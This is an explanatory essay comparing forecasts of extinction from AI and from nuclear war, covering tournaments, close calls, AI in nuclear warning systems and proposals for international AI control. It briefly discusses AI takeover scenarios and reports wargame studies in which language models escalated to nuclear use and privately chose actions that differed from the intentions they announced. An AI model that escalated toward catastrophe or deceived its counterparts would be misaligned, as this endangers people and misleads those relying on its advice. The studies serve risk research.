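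Both groups of participants also said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first when dividing a hypothetical $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet working on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as more neglected, but not as deserving more money overall. A signatory of the 2023 statement might have meant something similar by giving AI priority "alongside" nuclear war.

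### How many catastrophes would end in extinction

Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives the share of catastrophes that would leave almost nobody alive. That share is 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war among superforecasters, and 25% and 7% among experts.

The teams wrote that their nuclear figures were low because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and because some people live on isolated islands or in the Arctic, where nobody would aim a warhead. The teams disagreed about AI. Some found the takeover argument plausible, while others thought an AI system would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing millions of people in remote places.

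The superforecasters' share for AI also depends on the date, rising from 4% for catastrophes by 2050 to 18% by 2100. This suggests that they expected systems capable of killing everyone to arrive mostly after mid-century. The superforecasters who answered a later survey had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but raised this to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The AI experts raised their estimate from 2% to 6%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly as such AI would. The superforecasters' estimates were therefore low in large part because they doubted that such systems would arrive soon.

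### Four months of argument

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers had hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce an agreed set of forecasts. The two groups barely changed their forecasts on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where nobody would ever prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

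Participants have also offered fatigue as an explanation. By the time the two groups met, they had been forecasting for months, and the rules no longer required them to post in the discussions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people work on extinction risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

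Tiredness can't be the whole explanation, because the institute tried again in 2023 with sceptics and worried people who had agreed to work through their differences. They looked for nearer-term questions whose answers might bring the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that this would narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do such damage, and whether it would cause extinction or something less.

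### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that the results contradicted expectations of slow progress in AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
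| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, reading comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress every time, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts' smaller errors don't show that they are right about extinction, since a system can win a mathematics medal without being able or inclined to kill people. But the superforecasters had said that early AGI would raise their estimate of extinction risk more than fourfold. If they now expect AGI sooner, they should raise their 0.38% estimate to be consistent.

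Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a forecast that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. People who did well on the short-run questions didn't tend to give higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks, so the scores don't help much in choosing between the groups' estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

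Reciprocal scores support the lower figure. The fifth of AI experts who best predicted other people's answers put extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another well, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasting for years.

A comment in the online discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* also questions the usual reason for trusting superforecasters over specialists. The main study supporting that reason used a purpose-built algorithm to combine the superforecasters' answers, while the specialists used a prediction market with little trading. When both groups used markets, they did about equally well.

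### Are the probabilities worth using?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. People can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from past impacts and the physics of orbits. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no tested theory, so they consider a forecast of it a private hunch expressed as a number. They also argued that nobody can measure forecasters' skill at predicting such an event.

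Small probabilities are hard to test with the Brier score, a common scoring rule. It squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If AI causes no extinction, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and one of 0.38% scores about 0.00001. Both scores are nearly perfect, and one ordinary mistake on another question would affect a forecaster's record far more than the difference between them. Forecasters can therefore build an excellent record without anyone learning whether their small probabilities are ten times too high.

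The tournament's organisers anticipated part of this problem. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run indicators are hard to find.

The wording of a question can also change the estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in a million" instead of a percentage, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. Superforecasters are used to small probabilities, and many experts already had settled views, so wording probably affects both groups less, though how much less is unclear.

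Defenders of the numbers can reply that governments have to decide how much to spend on AI safety anyway, and that they assume a probability even if they don't state one. Written numbers at least let people see where they disagree. "Unlikely" could mean 1 in 20 to one adviser and 1 in 10,000 to another, and the two might agree on the word without noticing the difference.

That is a good reason to ask for probabilities, but it doesn't make them accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that readers shouldn't rely heavily on the medians as measurements, and a gap like that between 44 million and 37 million expected deaths is meaningless. Their objection also applies to extinction from nuclear war, which nobody has seen either. It is weaker for a nuclear catastrophe, where forecasters can at least argue about soot and harvests.

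### Ord, the AI researchers and other estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by about 2120 at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. These figures cover collapse without recovery as well as extinction. Ord's ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is 100 to 1, while the superforecasters' is about 5 to 1. Hadshar nonetheless writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between the risks. They do agree that nuclear war is at least 10 times as dangerous as natural threats such as asteroids.

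Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The average was about 16% because a minority gave very high figures, and this gap between median and average makes expected deaths hard to calculate. The survey question, like Carlsmith's estimate of 5% by 2070, also counts outcomes in which everyone survives but humanity loses power, so neither 5% figure is directly comparable to the tournament's 3%.

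In Hadshar's comparison, estimates of the risk of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI run from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, a factor of 20,000, although the dates and definitions vary. The institute's nuclear estimates run from 0.005% to 1.58%, a factor of about 300. The nuclear range would be much wider if it included the later estimate of 6 in a trillion per year, which is about 600,000 times lower than the superforecasters' annual risk to 2050.

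### The Lancet Commission

On 11 October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health launched its report in Berlin. According to press coverage, the Commission named 17 threats and judged that only two had "extinction potential" before 2100. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the two as malicious use of AI, for example to design biological weapons, and a nuclear war followed by famine.

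The Commission ranked the other 15 threats by how many disability-adjusted life years better policy could avert. A disability-adjusted life year is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. COVID-19 caused about 500 million of them, and each of the 15 threats could cause more than a billion avoidable ones by 2100. Obesity ranked first, with 23.1 billion.

The Commission had no record from which to model the two extinction threats. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the Commission relied on expert opinion and superforecasters, and put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists. These figures are rounded medians from the 2022 tournament. The Commission's authority may bring them to more readers, but it is not further evidence that they are right. The forecasts also closed a month before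 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The tournament's AI forecasts also don't quite match the threat that the Commission named, which was malicious use. The tournament asked about any extinction caused by AI, including through loss of control. The institute asked separately about engineered pathogens, and superforecasters put the chance of extinction from those by 2100 at 0.01%, compared with 0.4% for AI. Some may have counted a pandemic designed with AI only under AI, but if they didn't, bioweapons can explain very little of the 0.4%.

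The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely this century. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. It included AI, although nobody has made an AI system that could kill everyone either. AI models that can help with some biology already exist, which is a reason to treat the two cases differently. However, the 2022 forecasts don't quantify the danger from those models.

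Some people close to the technology would say the Commission's figures are far too low. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anderson points out that this is over three times the probability the AI specialists gave for the whole century. Hubinger has seen four more years of AI progress than they had, but he is one person, and journalists are more likely to quote an alarming estimate than a less alarming one.

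### Close calls

The evidence on nuclear war includes occasions when people nearly started one. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. In November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine that American ships were harassing reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo before a fellow officer talked him out of it.

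The Lancet Commission's report mentions 22 nuclear accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). If each close call had the same chance *p* of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all 21 would be:

(1 − *p*)²¹

With *p* at 1% this is 81%, and with *p* at 5% it is 34%, so either value is quite compatible with what happened. But if close calls continued at the same rate of one every three years, there would be about 25 more by 2100, and the chance that at least one led to nuclear war would be 22% if *p* were 1% and 72% if it were 5%.

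Much therefore depends on how dangerous each incident was. Petrov's superiors might have doubted the alarm even if he had believed it. Some forecasters in the tournament gave these incidents a lot of weight, while others thought any adjustment for them would be very subjective. Governments may also have kept other close calls secret. And most nuclear wars that began this way might kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

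A larger survey has since improved on the tournament's 13 nuclear experts. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*

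The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing at least 800 million people by 2050. Any war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million, so the 10 million threshold should have produced the higher probability, even with five fewer years. The two groups were different people, which may explain the mismatch, but it still shows that a superforecaster median can be off by a factor of two or more on a risk with an 80-year history.

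The survey also asked which policies would lower the risk. The policies in Open Nuclear Network's summary of the same title include a crisis communication network, secure against cyberattack, for all nuclear-armed states, and "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its own weapons could be launched by accident.

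## AI as a cause of nuclear war

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament answered separate questions about AI and nuclear war, but AI could make a nuclear war more or less likely. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) judged that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves in the near term. They saw much more potential for catastrophe in AI used "in, around, or against nuclear weapons". RAND examined the most extreme possibility, an AI that launches every warhead itself, but in the more plausible ones people still give the order to launch.

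### Warning and advice

According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders warned of incoming missiles have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check the warning and decide how to respond. AI could help sort the radar and satellite data, judge whether the attack is real, and draw up options.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy for connecting military command networks. The strategy relies on AI to interpret incoming information, and one of its aims is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same system. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command promised that a human would always make the final decision, but thought AI could conceivably be part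 of the systems supporting that decision.

Better warning could make war less likely. Software that compared several kinds of sensor might have caught the false alarm that Petrov faced in 1983. But even a very good system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare:

*share of alarms that are real = (chance of attack × chance of detecting it) ÷ chance of any alarm*

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. About 1% of its alarms would be real. If AI cut false alarms to one day in 100,000, that share would rise to about 9%, so most alarms would still be false. Officers who had learned to trust the improved system might find the remaining false alarms harder to dismiss. If they became more than ten times as likely to act on each one, the improved system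 would increase the risk of a mistaken response.

Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train such a system largely on simulations. An enemy could also try to feed it misleading signals.

AI Frontiers focuses more on the danger of speed. Glide weapons that use AI to steer around defences can get close before anyone detects them, which could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. How much of this danger comes from AI is debatable, since missiles fired from submarines near a coast have posed a similar problem since the Cold War.

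### Finding the weapons meant to retaliate

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines can survive such an attack because they are hard to find at sea, and truck-mounted missiles because they keep moving. If AI could locate them by combining satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals, an attacker might hope to destroy them in a first strike.

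The search would have to be almost perfect. If an attacker finds and destroys each of *n* launchers with probability *q*, the chance that at least one survives is:

1 − *q*ⁿ

With ten launchers, the chance that at least one survives is 65% if *q* is 90%, and still about 10% if *q* is 99%. One surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads. The formula assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. In practice, a method that finds one submarine may find all the similar ones, while a decoy that works against it once may keep working. The attacker could not be sure which would happen until the war began.

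The defender would be just as uncertain. A country that feared for its missiles might build more of them, scatter them during a crisis, or plan to launch as soon as it received a warning. Planning to launch on warning would make false alarms much more dangerous, so AI built to find missiles could raise the risk of war even if nobody used it in an attack.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran provides some evidence of what AI can do. AI Frontiers describes Iranian crews trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found and destroyed them. Hunting for truck-mounted nuclear missiles is a similar task, but drones would have much more trouble staying in the air over Russia or China. Submarines are even harder to find, because software cannot recover a sound that no sensor picked up.

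The same ability could help countries verify arms control. Lewis proposes a limit of 700 missiles and bombers, to be counted by satellite, and AI could search far more images than human analysts can. But a good enough map of a country's missiles would also help an enemy target them. The two uses conflict only partly, because verifying a treaty requires only an occasional count, while an attacker needs to know where every launcher is now. Satellite images also cannot show what is inside a missile. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under an earlier treaty had to measure neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical.

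### Attacking before a rival's AI is ready

A government might also start a war to stop a rival from developing very powerful AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks from AI. It argues that countries have a reason to attack if they believe that the first to control artificial general intelligence will be able to dominate everyone else. The reason is stronger if the leading country cannot convincingly promise not to use its AI to dominate others.

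On this reasoning, attacking looks better than waiting if:

*chance that the rival gains control × harm from its control > expected harm from attacking*

The decision to attack would depend on the attacker's beliefs, which could easily be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination. AI Frontiers adds that a rival's AI is much harder to assess than its ships or missiles. Many Americans misjudged even missiles in the 1950s, when they believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist.

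A state that attacks a nuclear-armed rival risks retaliation against its own cities, which is a powerful reason for restraint. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even in the late 1940s, when the Soviets had no bomb or had only just built one. But if AI seemed able to find the rival's submarines and mobile missiles, a state would expect less harm from attacking at the same time as it grew more afraid of waiting. A war might also begin with something less than a nuclear strike, such as sabotage of a data centre, which some strategists propose as a form of deterrence.

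### Language models as national leaders

Several groups have tested how language models behave when they play or advise national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) simulated 14 days of interaction among eight invented countries. In each run, copies of one model controlled all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The study ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting situations.

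GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7%. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and warned that the results depended on how they had written the prompts.

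A much more elaborate experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), made headlines. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

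At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons more often when it faced a deadline, in all of its games with a time limit compared with 17% of its open-ended games.

The rules partly explain this. Escalation damaged both sides' forces, but the side that escalated more gained territory from the other in proportion to the gap between their actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Some prompts also described the opportunity as one that might not come again. In response to the related criticism that the Cold War setting steered the models, Payne points out that the three models behaved very differently in it. This shows that the setting did not fully determine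 their choices, but the rules could still have pushed all three to escalate more.

The game also included random accidents, which could replace a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. Two of the three all-out wars resulted from these accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Three cases are far too few to support the ratio that a forum post drew from them in its headline, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*.

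*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice instead of having them play a game. Specialists wrote its 151 scenarios, which had real countries in the leading role, and each model answered each version of each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

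GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and used tactical weapons in 64% of its games for Payne. The gap between 64% and under 2% is smaller than it looks, because one figure counts games and the other counts answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a player has the same chance *p* of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, the chance of at least one use is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

If each decision carries about a 6% chance of nuclear use, a crisis with 16 decisions has a 63% chance of it. This conversion is rough, since nuclear moves tend to come in clusters, but it shows why a low rate per decision is not very reassuring. At 2% per decision, the same crisis would have a 28% chance of nuclear use.

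The advice was also unstable. A model answered only 43% of the escalation questions the same way on all five runs, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option on some runs but not others. Changing the country being advised from the United States to North Korea raised the share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use from 10% to 31%, though Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in the countries' nuclear policies.

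None of these experiments can give a probability of war. The models had nothing at stake, could not consult allies or generals, and could not launch real weapons. A government would also test and adapt a system before using it, and might choose a different model. The New York Post nevertheless called AI models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", although Payne's tournament had no human players. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the study as more carefully caveated than most headlines about it. The experiments are more useful as a warning against relying on AI models for advice in a crisis, because their answers can change when someone repeats the question.

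### Human control and the 2024 understanding

AI Frontiers presents the sceptical case that no government will let AI decide on nuclear war, because political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give away their most important decision. Nuclear weapons are also mostly meant for large targets chosen in advance, so armed forces gain less from using AI for nuclear strikes than in a fast-moving conventional war. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

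This is convincing about the authority to launch, although the most secret projects would probably not appear in published requests. It is less convincing about advice. If a president accepts a computer's assessment that an attack is real, that assessment may largely settle the decision to launch, even though the president has not knowingly handed the decision over. The essay partly concedes this when it warns that AI-generated images have already misled leaders of nuclear powers. It concludes that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misjudgement and shorter decision times.

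Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Their political statement was not a treaty, and it neither defined human control nor provided a way to verify it. A leader who approved a launch because of a faulty AI warning would still be complying with the statement.

Biden has since left office, but both countries' commitments appear to stand. In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues still counted the United States and China among the seven nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, that have promised human control in some form. America's defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop. The dialogue on nuclear risks that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised in Shenzhen would be an obvious place to agree on what human control requires of warning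 systems.

### Counting such a war only once

Because a nuclear war that AI helped to cause counts towards both risks, anyone who wants the combined risk has to subtract the overlap:

*P(either) = P(AI catastrophe) + P(nuclear catastrophe) − P(both)*

The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear war, which add up to 6.13%. Suppose that one percentage point of each figure refers to the same wars. The combined risk is then 5.13%. The safest method is to divide the possibilities into separate groups before adding anything, as in this invented split:

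| Type of catastrophe | Probability | Part of nuclear risk? | Part of AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that would have happened without AI | 3% | Yes | No |
| Nuclear war that would not have happened without AI | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| AI catastrophe without nuclear war | 1.13% | No | Yes |

All three groups need the same threshold. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least one million people, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum as one that kills at least 100 million, so their categories include many wars too small for this table.

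The table does not show wars that AI prevents. If AI improved warning and verification enough to prevent wars that had a 0.4% chance of happening, the nuclear risk without AI would be 3.4%. AI would have raised that risk by 0.6 percentage points, rather than the 1 point in the middle row.

Removing either the AI or the warheads would prevent the wars in the middle row. Someone evaluating either AI controls or nuclear disarmament can therefore count preventing all of those wars as a benefit. But a government that did both could not add the two benefits together, because it can prevent each war only once.

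## Proposals to control AI as nuclear weapons are controlled

Since 2023, people who fear a catastrophe from AI have proposed AI equivalents of the International Atomic Energy Agency, nuclear deterrence and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### An inspection agency

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an inspectorate for superintelligence. They wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA". Governments established the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting material from civilian nuclear sites into weapons.

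The AI agency would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test systems against safety standards, and restrict how companies released them. Tracking computing power and electricity use would help it find these projects. OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies begin voluntarily and that individual countries follow with their own rules. They also raised the possibility of capping how much the most advanced systems could improve each year.

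They wanted the agency to focus on existential risk from systems far more capable than those of 2023. They thought existing models posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and they opposed requiring licences or audits for models well below the threshold. They rejected a complete halt because it would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, would give a similar agency more power. Computer hardware would report its use directly to the agency, and the limits agreed with member countries would have the force of law. The agency could lower those limits as software improved. Countries that refused to join would lose access to the best chips.

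*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limitations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and software is harder to monitor than uranium. Governments also disagree about the danger from AI, whereas the danger of nuclear weapons was clear after Hiroshima.

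The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to start by inspecting the leading AI countries, the United States and China. The mutual inspections between the United States and Russia under New START are a closer precedent, but they stopped in 2020.

Baker, whose 2023 study of nuclear arms control is among the 43, is more hopeful. He argues that checking compliance with an AI agreement might be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. This is a good reply to the objection about software, but it doesn't solve the problem of enforcement. The IAEA can report violations but depends on governments to punish them.

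### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which could work without an agency. Hendrycks organised the 2023 statement, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The system's name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

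Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain dominance by building superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how this might escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. If the threat is convincing, states hold back from such projects and their rivals don't have to sabotage them. Such a system might arise without any agreement, because countries have often sabotaged their rivals' military technology.

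MAIM is based on the assumption that a rival might succeed and dominate everyone else, or might lose control of its system and endanger everyone, including itself. A state could therefore have a reason to stop even a friendly country's project. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without the threat of force would be ineffective, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

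The resemblance to mutual assured destruction is looser than the name suggests. A country that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, but a country that provokes sabotage may lose only a project. Let *G* be what a state would gain from a successful bid for dominance, *C* what it would lose through sabotage, and *s* the chance that sabotage works. The bid is a bad bet only if:

*s* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

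Suppose the state would gain 100 units from success. If it would lose 10 units from sabotage, the chance of sabotage working must exceed 91% to deter the attempt. If it would lose 1,000 units from failure, as it might when cities are at stake, a chance above 9% is enough. MAIM therefore needs a much more reliable threat than nuclear deterrence does.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage would be so reliable. They are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that appears harmless. Iran's nuclear programme also survived sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010, but Iran later enriched more uranium than before.

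A defender of MAIM can reply that states take enormous risks when they fear a decisive shift in power. Rendall and colleagues accept this and cite the American response to Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. But the threat of attack might then become convincing only when there was little time left to stop the AI. Before then, fear of a shift in power could also start a preventive war.

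### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a draft treaty that would prohibit even human-level AI until the international community was confident it could control it. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Soares, have since written a much more detailed draft.

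Their main model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and like that treaty, the draft promises members the benefits of peaceful uses. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. The main rules are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology.
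- Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors must be in a declared and monitored building.
- Researchers may not do work that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

Several models available in 2025 already exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists.

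The draft treaty presumes the harm, human extinction, by defining superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build such a system. Scher and colleagues write that a single superintelligence built outside the treaty would be "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange".

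Scher and colleagues don't expect the world to survive even one failure of an AI treaty, so their draft is stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which it is modeled. That treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. All four now have nuclear weapons, though the world has survived these failures so far.

Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt the forbidden work. Chips would be easier to disable if they were kept in known buildings.

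OpenAI's leaders had warned that a halt would require global surveillance. Scher and colleagues reply that monitoring under the treaty would mostly cover data centres, since 16 H100 processors cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many. They accept that governments could abuse the new powers, but think a race to superintelligence is more likely to lead to tyranny, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

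This reply works better for the rules on chips than for the rules on research. By their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but governments would still have to interview those people and gather intelligence on their work. A coalition led by the United States and China could probably stop a smaller country by force, but if either of them broke the treaty, the other would face the same problem as under MAIM.

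Scher and colleagues admit that neither country is currently willing to sign, and propose starting with less demanding measures to build confidence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without making others do the same, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

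### What inspectors would have to find

Verification matters because a country may be willing to hold back only if it knows that its rivals are doing the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the usual case for racing, present it as a game between two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

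Suppose a treaty imposed a 2-point penalty on a country caught racing alone. Racing alone would then be worth 2 points, less than the 3 each country gets if both hold back. But a country that suspected its rival of racing in secret would still do better to race. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why penalties are not enough without a way to detect cheating.

| Proposal | What someone must detect | Closest nuclear task |
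|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Projects above the threshold, and whether their systems meet safety standards | Checking uranium and plutonium at declared civilian sites |
| MAIM | A rival's bid for dominance, early enough to stop it and probably without the rival's help | Spying on a secret weapons programme |
| Treaty | Large groups of chips, what they are computing, and forbidden research | Checking declared sites, looking for secret ones and watching weapons scientists |

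Nuclear inspectors look for material that is hard to make and fairly easy to recognise. The IAEA treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors compare a country's records with what they measure, install seals and cameras where material is stored, and take swabs that can pick up tiny particles of enriched uranium.

Chips are not radioactive, so a hidden store of them is harder to detect, but in other ways they are promising to track. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows IAEA inspections under a separate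 arrangement. The draft suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

The limit of 16 H100 processors is meant to make secret training too slow. Together, these chips can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The time that a training run takes is:

*time = operations needed ÷ operations per second*

At full speed, a run of 10²² operations would take about a week, and a run of 10²⁴ would take two years. Someone could try to cheat by connecting many small groups of chips, so the draft also limits the connections between them.

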